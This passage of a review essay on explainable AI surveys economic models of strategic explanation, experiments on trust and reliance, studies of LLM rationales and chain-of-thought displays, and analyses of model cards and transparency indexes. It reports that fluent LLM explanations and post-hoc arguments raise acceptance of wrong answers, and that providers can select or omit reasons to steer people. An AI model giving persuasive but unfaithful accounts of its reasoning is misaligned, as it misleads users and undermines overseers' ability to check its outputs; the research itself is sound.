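The profit motive is the easiest to quantify. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) noted that few companies offered explanations to consumers and suggested that money might change this. They imagine a platform that sells advertising space next to explanations. A company rejects a job applicant, selects an explanation and sends it to the platform, where advertisers bid for the space within a tenth of a second. An applicant who reads that knowing Python would have led to an interview also sees an advertisement for a Python course. This might suit everybody, since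 the applicant gets an explanation that the company would not otherwise have provided.

A conflict of interest can arise when several explanations are valid. In Greene and colleagues' example, a job candidate, Sally, would have got the interview if she had known Python, had three more years of experience, or had an MBA from a top business school. Learning Python is probably the easiest option for her. But if business schools pay more for advertising than Python courses do, the employer earns more by telling her to get the MBA.

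They simulated a lender in this position, using the German loan data and assuming that advertisers would pay ten times as much for four of the inputs, such as housing and employment. They then scaled the results up to the 75.5 million credit card applications they estimate Americans make each year. At that scale, ordinary explanations brought in $4.5 million, and favouring the four valuable inputs raised this to $9.4 million. Padding explanations with an unnecessary valuable input and also refusing more people raised it to $45 million, because advertisements beside refusals earn more.

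Those large percentage increases follow largely from the assumed tenfold price difference, and the sums are small. On these assumptions, a refusal with a valuable input earns about 88 cents in advertising (a 2.56% chance of a click worth $34.40). No sensible lender would turn away a good customer for that, and the simulation leaves out the lost lending income. But choosing the more lucrative of two explanations costs the lender almost nothing, so even a few cents could influence the choice. Greene and colleagues expect reputation to limit the practice, but that limit seems weak when the recipient never sees the explanations the company rejected.

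### The argument against post-hoc explanations

Bordt and colleagues' case against post-hoc explanations in adversarial settings has several steps, and some are stronger than others.

Trusting a decision, contesting it and doing better next time all require a true explanation, but they don't require the same amount of truth. An applicant who wants a loan next year can use the statement "with a debt of 4 you would have passed" regardless of who selected it or what it leaves out, as long as the bank keeps its rule. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs the explanation that the bank has most reason to withhold. Selective explanations therefore harm people contesting a decision far more than they harm people planning their next application.

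Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. They used four methods to explain one person's predicted income. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while another method ranked capital gains first. For the German loan data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. In their view, no test could establish which explanation was correct, because each method measures something slightly different.

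One reply draws on the two-baseline example, where anyone can read the whole rule in one line and see why the bank refused the applicant. The two attributions differ because one compares the applicant with average applicants and the other with successful ones. If the bank has to state its comparison group, each attribution is definite and someone with access to the model can check it. Similarly, Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method companies should use in which situation and, until then, to make companies disclose their method and settings.

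Bordt and colleagues argue that fixing the method is not enough, because the explanation also depends on which model the company built, and many different models work about equally well. They trained two kinds of model on records of diabetes patients. The two agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain those predictions differently even for a patient on whom the models agreed. With two models of the German loan data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other. An examiner would struggle to prove that a bank chose its model for the explanations it produces, because every bank has to choose some model and can give good reasons for its choice. A rule that fixes only the method therefore leaves a real gap, though probably a smaller one than letting the bank choose the method, since a bank uses one model for all its applicants and cannot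 tailor it to each applicant.

A further experiment casts doubt on how much these charts reveal. Bordt and colleagues trained one model to recognise breast cancer, with 96% accuracy, and another of the same kind on random diagnoses, which made it useless. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

The last step of the argument is that outsiders can't tell whether the company's explanation has anything to do with its model unless they can query the model. If they can, they don't need the explanation, because they can test the decisions themselves, for example by submitting thousands of made-up applicants who differ only in sex.

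This is persuasive for an examiner looking for discrimination, but less so for an individual applicant, who wants to know what to change and would learn little from a statistical test of the whole system. If a trusted examiner spot-checked the bank's letters, the explanations could be checked and still be useful to the applicant. Several explanations are also better than one, because a bank that had to give our applicant both the income route and the debt route would have less room to steer them. But the bank would still decide which reasons to include, and it could leave out an unlawful reason just as easily from a list of five as from a list of one.

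Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests might look much like explanation methods, but the important point for them is that the examiner designs and runs the tests. They also admit that an examiner with full access to the code and data would need a large staff, and that nobody had yet studied how well simpler, interpretable models work when the parties are opponents. The argument is therefore strongest against explanations that the provider selects, and it leaves open what happens when the overseer selects them.

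### When the regulator chooses the explanation

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) formally analyzes a case in which a lender builds a scoring model too complicated for its regulator to understand in full. The regulator can either allow only simple models or allow complex ones and set conditions on a simple summary of them. The summary is a weighted sum of a few inputs that comes as close as possible to the model's predictions.

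In the model, the lender wants only accurate predictions, while the regulator has its own ideal scoring rule and judges any other rule by its squared distance from that ideal. The regulator also knows as much as the lender does about borrowers and their chances of repaying. Under these conditions, the lender obeys the regulator on everything the summary covers and does what it prefers on the rest.

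Suppose a manager scores job candidates on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their CV, and the company worries that the scores disadvantage women. A summary designed to capture as much as possible of the scoring model's average behaviour might show only the effect of the degree, because that varies more between candidates. The manager could then still penalise gaps as heavily as before, so the company needs a summary that covers the gaps.

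Blattner and colleagues prove a general condition for when to allow complex models. Write *L* for the lender's ideal rule and *R* for the regulator's, and let err(*g*) be the average squared error that remains after the best simple summary of *g*. When the two sides want different rules for the same population, the regulator should allow complex models if

err(*L* − *R*) < err(*R*).

The regulator does better with a complex model and a good summary than with a ban on complex models when its disagreement with the lender is easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal rule. A ban makes sense only if the disagreement is large or hard to summarise. The best summary provably concentrates on the inputs behind the disagreement, whereas many popular explanation methods are designed to describe a model's overall behaviour.

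They tested this on the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each person. The regulator in the test wanted to narrow the gap in scores between minority and other applicants, and its summary could cover only five variables. The table gives the results for a lender that approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

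| What the regulator allows | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, no conditions | 4.55 | 0.093 |
| Only a simple five-variable model | 1.79 | 0.110 |
| Any model, with conditions on the five variables that best predict repayment | 0.87 | 0.103 |
| Any model, with conditions on the five variables that best predict minority status | 0.04 | 0.103 |

The complex model with a well-chosen summary was both fairer and more accurate than the simple model. This is encouraging for regulators and counts against the view that only simple models are safe. However, the regulator in this test is unusually powerful. It knows the population, picks the five variables, sets their weights in the summary, and can be sure that the lender has shown it the real model. A regulator would have much less power if the lender chose the five variables. The data also cover only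 people who had opened a card, and the researchers had to infer minority status from names and addresses.

### When customers and applicants respond

Other models ask what happens once companies have to explain themselves and people react. Mohammadi and colleagues study two firms that compete for the same customers. A customer's satisfaction with a firm is

θ*q* − *p* − *t*(1 − ξ)|*x* − *e*|,

plus a constant. Here *q* is the product's quality, θ is how much this customer cares about quality, and *p* is the price. The last term is the annoyance of a poorly fitting explanation: *x* is the kind of explanation that suits the customer, *e* is the kind that the firm gives, and *t* sets how much a mismatch matters. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A policy-maker chooses the level and either requires it or merely recommends it.

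Mohammadi and colleagues find that requiring some explanation often makes society better off, but requiring complete explanations can leave both firms and customers worse off. A recommendation sometimes works as well as a requirement. When explanations must be complete (ξ = 1), the last term vanishes, so firms can no longer appeal to different customers through different explanations. If firms keep some freedom, they can offer different explanations and avoid a price war. Avoiding a price war does not by itself help customers, but the researchers argue that customers can also gain from the greater variety.

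Firms in the model can also choose whether to follow the policy-maker's recommended level of explanation. When customers choose mainly by explanation and the firms use different methods, neither firm follows a recommendation for a low level. If the recommended level is high enough, the better firm explains and takes customers from its rival, which does not explain. This resembles unravelling, but the better firm explains because customers enjoy explanations, not because an explanation proves anything.

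The title's warning about harm to consumers needs some care, because the model assumes that explanations cost nothing to produce and are always true, and that every customer buys from one of two firms. Although the paper illustrates its idea with a refused loan, nobody in the model is refused anything. Its results may apply to people choosing between two banks' credit cards, but they have little bearing on an applicant who wants to contest a decision.

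*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a firm can benefit from revealing its decision rule, although companies often resist transparency because they expect people to game the system. In the paper's model, some of the traits a firm looks at make a person more productive, while others are only correlated with productivity. People can improve either kind with effort, and strong candidates find the productive kind easier to improve than weak ones do. Once the firm reveals its rule, everyone imitates the superficial traits, which then stop being informative, so strong candidates have to distinguish themselves by improving the traits that matter. The firm can end up with better predictions and more capable people, while the candidates, who put in the effort, are not always better off. A company might therefore favour transparency for reasons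 that have little to do with the interests of the people it judges.

The most discouraging results concern recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision next time. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) examine whether such advice leads to more mistakes overall. They assume that a lender already uses the most accurate rule possible and treats a wrong refusal and a wrong approval as equally bad. Its pass mark therefore lies where applicants are equally likely to repay or default. The advice describes the smallest change that would get an applicant approved, so anyone who follows it ends up exactly at the pass mark.

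Fokkema and colleagues call applicants compliant if their chance of repaying rises to match their new details, and defiant if only the details change. (Taking cough drops before a Covid symptom check would be defiant in this sense.) They prove that mistakes increase in both cases.

If the bank refuses 1,000 applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying, it makes about 100 mistakes, because about 100 of them would have repaid. If all 1,000 follow the advice, the bank approves them. About 500 then default if they are compliant, because their chance of repaying rises to 50%, and about 900 default if they are defiant, because their chance stays at 10%. The advice moves people from a region where the bank was fairly sure of its decision to one where its decision is no better than chance.

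This does not necessarily harm applicants. In the compliant case, about 500 people receive and repay loans that the bank would otherwise have refused them. Counting mistakes leaves out that gain, and it treats a default, which can ruin someone's finances, as no worse than a wrongful refusal. The result also depends on the pass mark. Suppose the lender, like the one in the credit card test, approves only people with at least an 85% chance of repaying. Refusing someone with a 50% chance is a mistake half the time. If that person follows the advice and truly reaches 85%, approving them is a mistake only 15% of the time, so the advice reduces mistakes. Still, Fokkema and colleagues report that mistakes increased in a large majority of their experiments with real and simulated data. They conclude that recourse is unsuitable for wide use unless it nearly always helps, a standard that few consumer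 protections would meet.

Their analysis of how lenders would respond is more troubling for applicants. A lender that expects people to follow its advice without becoming more creditworthy has an incentive to adjust its rule in advance to cancel the effect. It then makes as many mistakes as if it had given no advice, and the effort on both sides is wasted. The researchers found an advantage only when applicants do become more creditworthy, in which case the lender's adjustment reduces mistakes. The simplest adjustment is to raise the pass mark, which means that some people who would once have got the loan outright must first follow the lender's advice.

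## Experiments with people: whom explanations help

The models in the previous section mostly assume that people make sensible use of the explanations they get. Researchers can test this by giving people a task and an AI's advice, showing only some of them an explanation, and comparing the results.

### Trust and well-placed reliance

Trust is how people feel about a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is following the system's advice, and it is well placed when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

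Suppose loan officers see a model's recommendation to approve or refuse each applicant, and the model is right in a share *p* of cases. The officers accept a share *a* of its right recommendations and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Their share of correct decisions is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

An explanation that only makes the officers more trusting raises *a* and *b* by the same amount, *d*. The rate at which they follow the model also rises by *d*, but their accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1)*d*. If *d* is 10 percentage points and the model is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 8 points. If the model is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change.

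The vendor gains in both cases, because a bank is more likely to renew a contract for software that its staff follow. The bank gains only in the first case. Applicants whom the model wrongly refuses lose in both, because an officer willing to overrule it was their best chance of getting a loan. Average accuracy can therefore rise while these applicants do worse.

Research on explanations often measures users' trust, which is what matters most to the vendor. *Explanation matters*, by Hamm, Klesel and colleagues, introduces explainable AI as a promising way to improve the adoption of AI. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) covers 90 studies, of which 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an experiment on a tuning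 task in which every format of explanation raised people's trust scores. A vendor would welcome that result, but trust scores don't measure whether the trust was deserved.

### The first large experiments

Even engineers, the main users of explanations, often misread them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. The researchers had built common faults into the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which put a spike in the chart of age against income. Four of the 11 noticed something odd, but another accepted the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants identified 2.5 of six problems, although they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out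 of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them doctored charts that showed the least important inputs as the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably. More experienced people were harder to fool, and participants read the charts of an interpretable model more accurately than those from SHAP. The study shows how much can go wrong even when nobody has a reason to mislead anyone. It also weakens the hope that engineers will catch faults on behalf of people who never see an explanation.

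Perhaps the remedy is a model simple enough to read directly, as Rudin argues. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its weights or didn't.

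People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They didn't follow its advice more closely, though on typical apartments they would have done better to copy it. The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

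Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People also corrected mistakes better when they had written down their own estimates before seeing the model. These results don't refute the case for simple models, which a regulator can still check by hand. But a loan officer who can read the rule won't necessarily notice when it makes a mistake, and a one-line warning may help more than seeing the rule.

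Earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was better at the task than the people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people defer to it will raise their scores, and using the AI alone would raise accuracy further.

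Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and ran them with 1,626 participants. In two tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and in the third they answered questions from the American law-school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, but no explanation. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations gave no significant benefit on any of the three tasks.

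That average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found its mistakes easy to spot.

### Explanations with nothing in them

If explanations work mainly by reassuring people, an empty one should work almost as well. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from an experiment at a library photocopier. People let a stranger go first 60% of the time when the stranger only asked to use the machine, and 93% of the time when the stranger added "because I have to make copies". Giving a real reason, being in a rush, raised this only to 94%.

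Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to use a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones, and one saw empty ones, such as the claim that the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Participants trusted the app about equally with real and empty explanations, and less with none. None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of ten in each of the other groups. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, but the empty explanations may have led several people to overrule the preference of the mother, the person affected by the choice.

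A larger experiment measured satisfaction and learning separately. For *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming their state pensions. After each practice case, one group read a useful explanation from an AI, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group read an empty explanation, that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third read nothing. Everyone then took a test without help. The average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty, so a company that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction would have no reason to pay for useful ones.

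Empty or false explanations don't always persuade people to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them bogus explanations of an AI's predictions. Those people were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition, which is easier to do when judging pop songs than pension rules.

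### Language models and visible reasoning

Language models explain their answers by default, in fluent prose, whether or not the answers are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot, half of which were wrong. When the answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers was high because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. They were also much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when an answer included an explanation.

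Links to sources did better, raising agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowering agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when the explanation was consistent (83%). A developer that polishes its chatbot's prose without improving its accuracy could therefore make the errors harder to find.

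Newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how this reasoning affects people who can follow an argument but can't easily check the answer. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

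| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument but not for the raw chain of thought, which helped people recognise right answers and made no difference to how they judged wrong ones. Seeing arguments both for and against an answer helped people most in rejecting errors. Each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points mean little.

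The ratings of helpfulness are more troubling. People most often rated the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of the time), even though a different model wrote them after DeepSeek R1 had already answered. They rated the raw chain of thought helpful least often (56.5%). When people found the raw chain helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of the raw text, and ratings like these would give them little reason to change.

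People find it especially hard to notice when a chain of thought leaves something out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, along with an AI's moral verdict and its chain of thought. They had planted a flaw in most of the chains. People reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of the 39% were probably lucky guesses. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the system.

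Omission is also the safest way for a provider to steer an applicant without lying. Unlike Park's participants, who could see the picture, a refused applicant has only the letter to go on.

The explanations people prefer aren't always the ones that help them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning with 50 participants. People preferred reasoning organised into plans or smaller subproblems, but they were better at finding planted errors in a plain sequence of steps. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms. The review *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recounts an older finding that, when an AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people's greater understanding and trust partly explained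 why they relied on the AI too much.

### Where explanations improved decisions

Several of these experiments did find benefits. The pension explanations taught people a rule (claim later if you expect to live longer) that they could apply to new cases without the AI. These explanations clearly helped more than empty ones. Compared with no explanation, they significantly raised the bonuses people earned, though the difference in average error could have been due to chance. People also judged individual answers better when shown Kim's sources and contradictions or Palod's arguments against the answer.

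In each case, the explanation gave people a rule, a document, or a reason to doubt, which they could use for themselves. A person who reads that Brazil has 213 million people and South America 430 million can work out that Brazil doesn't hold two-thirds of the continent's population. A loan officer who sees a chart showing that income lowered a score by 40 points can't check it this way, because they have no independent idea of what the number should be. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work for the claims that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people verify only when it takes little effort.

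People's knowledge of the subject probably matters too. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites research in which no type of explanation helped people who knew little about the subject very much. But Palod's results don't fully match this finding. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 47% of answers correctly with no explanation and 59% with the raw chain of thought, while those who already knew the answer did best with no explanation.

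The AI in these experiments was also wrong unusually often. Palod and colleagues deliberately set its accuracy at 50%, because with a nearly perfect AI, even people who accept every answer are rarely wrong. Today's best models make far fewer mistakes on ordinary questions, and by the formula above, extra trust in them usually helps. But it doesn't help the person harmed by a rare mistake, and someone who has seen a model get hundreds of cases right may be less inclined to check the next one.

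### The person the decision is about

In nearly all of these experiments, participants could accept or reject the AI's advice, a choice that refused applicants don't have. An explanation is useful to those applicants if it helps them judge whether the refusal was fair, understand it well enough to act, and challenge it if it was wrong.

Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment on the moderation of online comments, in which empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. In another experiment they describe, an empty explanation increased trust when people believed it came from a human, but not when they believed it came from a machine. A bank's customers might therefore accept a decision more readily if an employee signs the vague letter explaining it, even when a model made the decision.

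In one study, people without expertise felt that they understood a system after reading explanations of individual decisions, but they rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. Most applicants get an explanation of one decision and no test, so they may never discover what they have misunderstood.

Feeling fairly treated has some value in itself, and an applicant who receives a clear and true reason may be glad to drop a hopeless complaint. But a bank also benefits if applicants with good complaints drop theirs. Measures of perceived fairness don't distinguish between these outcomes. Researchers could test for the difference by refusing participants fictional loans, some of them for an unlawful reason, and recording who appeals. A good explanation would increase appeals among the wrongly refused and reduce them among the rest. None of the experiments described here measured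 this, so they can't show whether explanations help people contest decisions.

### How few explanation methods face a test with people

Most papers proposing explanation methods seem to include no experiment with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested explanations on people.

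That figure is almost certainly too low. The search terms did not include "user study", a common name for such an experiment, so the search probably missed Bansal's paper. Suh and colleagues also mention a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which evaluated their methods with users. Even at that rate, most methods reach companies without evidence that anyone understands their output better.

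Suh and colleagues report that papers without human tests almost always present measures of the algorithm's performance, sometimes with a few sample explanations. This evidence mainly helps other researchers compare methods. It may be enough for engineers, although Kaur's results suggest that explanations need to be tested with them too. It doesn't show whether the explanations help loan officers or applicants.

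Existing tests often involve the wrong people. Many of the 128 papers tested tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts on college students, and some relied on two or three specialists. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, and the pension experiment suggests that an empty explanation could pass that test.

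## Studies of published documentation: model cards, system cards and required disclosures

A model card describes how a model performs on everyone, unlike a refusal letter, which explains one decision to one person. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format. Eight of its nine authors were at Google. It recommended that every released model come with a card of one or two pages, with nine sections covering matters such as intended uses, test results and ethical risks. It listed seven kinds of reader, most of whom would build, buy or regulate models. The last group was the people a model affects, who could "use information in the card to pursue remedies".

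The test results matter most for that purpose. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report them separately for groups such as women and older people, and for combinations of groups. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which the judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men in the factories. The paper's sample card, for a smile detector, shows that when the detector reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

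The choice of error rate can also favour one side. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the operators of a surveillance system may want it to miss nobody, while the people under surveillance want it not to flag them wrongly. In lending, the bank worries about approving people who default, and the applicant worries about being wrongly refused. They advise developers to publish the rate of every type of error and explain which ones they tried hardest to reduce. If our vendor did this, the refused applicant's lawyer could use that information to argue the applicant's case.

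But the proposal allowed developers to withhold proprietary training techniques and to give only basic details of their training data. The paper's second sample card, for a model that detects abusive comments, describes the training data as "proprietary". Mitchell and colleagues also accepted that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and thought it unlikely that any standard would soon prevent misleading cards. They hoped that outside audits would make up for this. A later review, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), mentions a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

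### What developers fill in

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 models, of which the 32,111 with a card accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched each card for keywords to see which sections its author had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
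|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The training section of a model card mostly helps other engineers reproduce or adapt the model. The sections that would help someone decide whether to trust the model are usually missing, and Liang and colleagues found that they became rarer over time while training sections became more common. The evaluation sections that did exist tended to give one overall score, which can hide poor results for a particular group. They largely omitted the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues considered central.

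Effort explains some of this. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched the text of a template that model-building software fills in automatically. A person may have written the other 97, in a set of 32,111 cards. Hugging Face's research with its users had found that limitations and intended uses were the hardest sections to write, so a missing section may only mean that its author was busy.

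Developers are probably also protecting themselves. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for instance that the model was not intended for production, compared with 12% across all the cards. A disclaimer can be a useful warning, but it also moves responsibility from the developer to whoever ignores it, and popular models have the most users who might complain.

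Later studies have mixed findings. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) collected the cards of the 10,000 most downloaded models in October 2023 and found that most were incomplete and some were barely altered copies of other cards. It proposes software that writes a card from the model's research paper and code. This would fill the empty sections, but the software can't report results for older applicants if nobody has tested the model on them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, far higher than Liang's figure for evaluation. The sample is small and its categories differ from Liang's, so it is hard to say how much practice had improved. Only about 20% of the cards had anything on interpretability.

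### Who gained when someone wrote the missing cards

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. A Hugging Face employee, one of the paper's authors, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes and ran to some 600 words. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. Their estimate of the effect is a difference between two differences:

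effect = (change in downloads with a new card) − (change in downloads without one).

Subtracting the change in downloads for the comparison models removes the effect of anything that affected all the models at once, such as a busy week on the site. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2% with a new card and 2.4% without, so the cards made no difference. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% with a new card, with a margin of error from about 11% to 47%, and the comparison models showed no significant change.

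The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this isn't very convincing. They uploaded the second batch only a week later, so its three weeks should have included the holiday too, and the holiday would also have reduced downloads of the comparison models. With so few models, a handful of unusual ones could explain the gap between the batches. The safest reading is that a good card sometimes attracts users, but nobody yet knows how often.

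If the 29% is real, the clearest beneficiaries are the model's developer, who gains users, and Hugging Face, which gains traffic. Users may benefit too, because they can see what a model is for without trying it, but a download count can't show whether they chose well. Suppose 1,000 people a week download a model that is unsuitable for 200 of them. A candid card might turn away those 200 and attract 100 others for whom the model works. Downloads would fall by 10%, but the number of people with a suitable model would rise from 800 to 900. A developer who judged cards by downloads would conclude that the candid card had failed and would remove its limitations section.

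If 40 minutes spent writing a card can bring in 29% more users, it is puzzling that many developers don't already do it. Perhaps they don't care how many people use a model they have given away, or don't know that cards have this effect. The experiment measured nothing that happened after the download, so it doesn't show whether cards help the people a model affects.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

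Most of the Hugging Face cards come from small teams or individuals. For the large developers, the best evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. (Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that other products build on.) The index has 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company has made public, with one point for each yes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) devotes 34 questions to what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 cover its use after release. One question asks for the five largest sources of licensed training data, and another how much water the final training run consumed.

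| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 owed much to a change of method. In 2023 the researchers gathered public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that 14 of the 19 companies asked did so, and that they disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Some of this was easy to give, such as a statement that the company used no human labour to create its data. Still, companies had withheld a good deal that they were willing to publish when asked.

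The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and scored some secretive companies for the first time. The mean would probably have dropped even if no company had changed its behaviour. But Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six. New questions alone are unlikely to have affected companies so unequally. Some evidence of reduced disclosure also doesn't depend on scoring. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

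Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, who uses their models and how that use affects the economy. They disclosed more about their tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, and without that a reader can't tell a capable model from one that has seen the answers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney, which scored lowest with 14 points each, shared nothing about their data, their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce those risks.

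The scores fit the idea that companies disclose more when their customers have more bargaining power. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, these three and Amazon, which also focuses on businesses, earned around five times as many points as the other nine companies on questions about what goes into a model. A corporate buyer who may end up in court over a supplier's data has a reason to ask about it and can buy elsewhere, whereas a person using a free chatbot rarely asks or switches. But Amazon scored in the middle overall, so the type of customer can't be the whole explanation. The top scorers also have less to lose from disclosure than a market leader whose training methods rivals want to copy.

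Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have no reason to aim for a high one. In the economists' argument about silence, buyers punish every firm that discloses less than its rivals. Here, only companies near the bottom seem to be punished.

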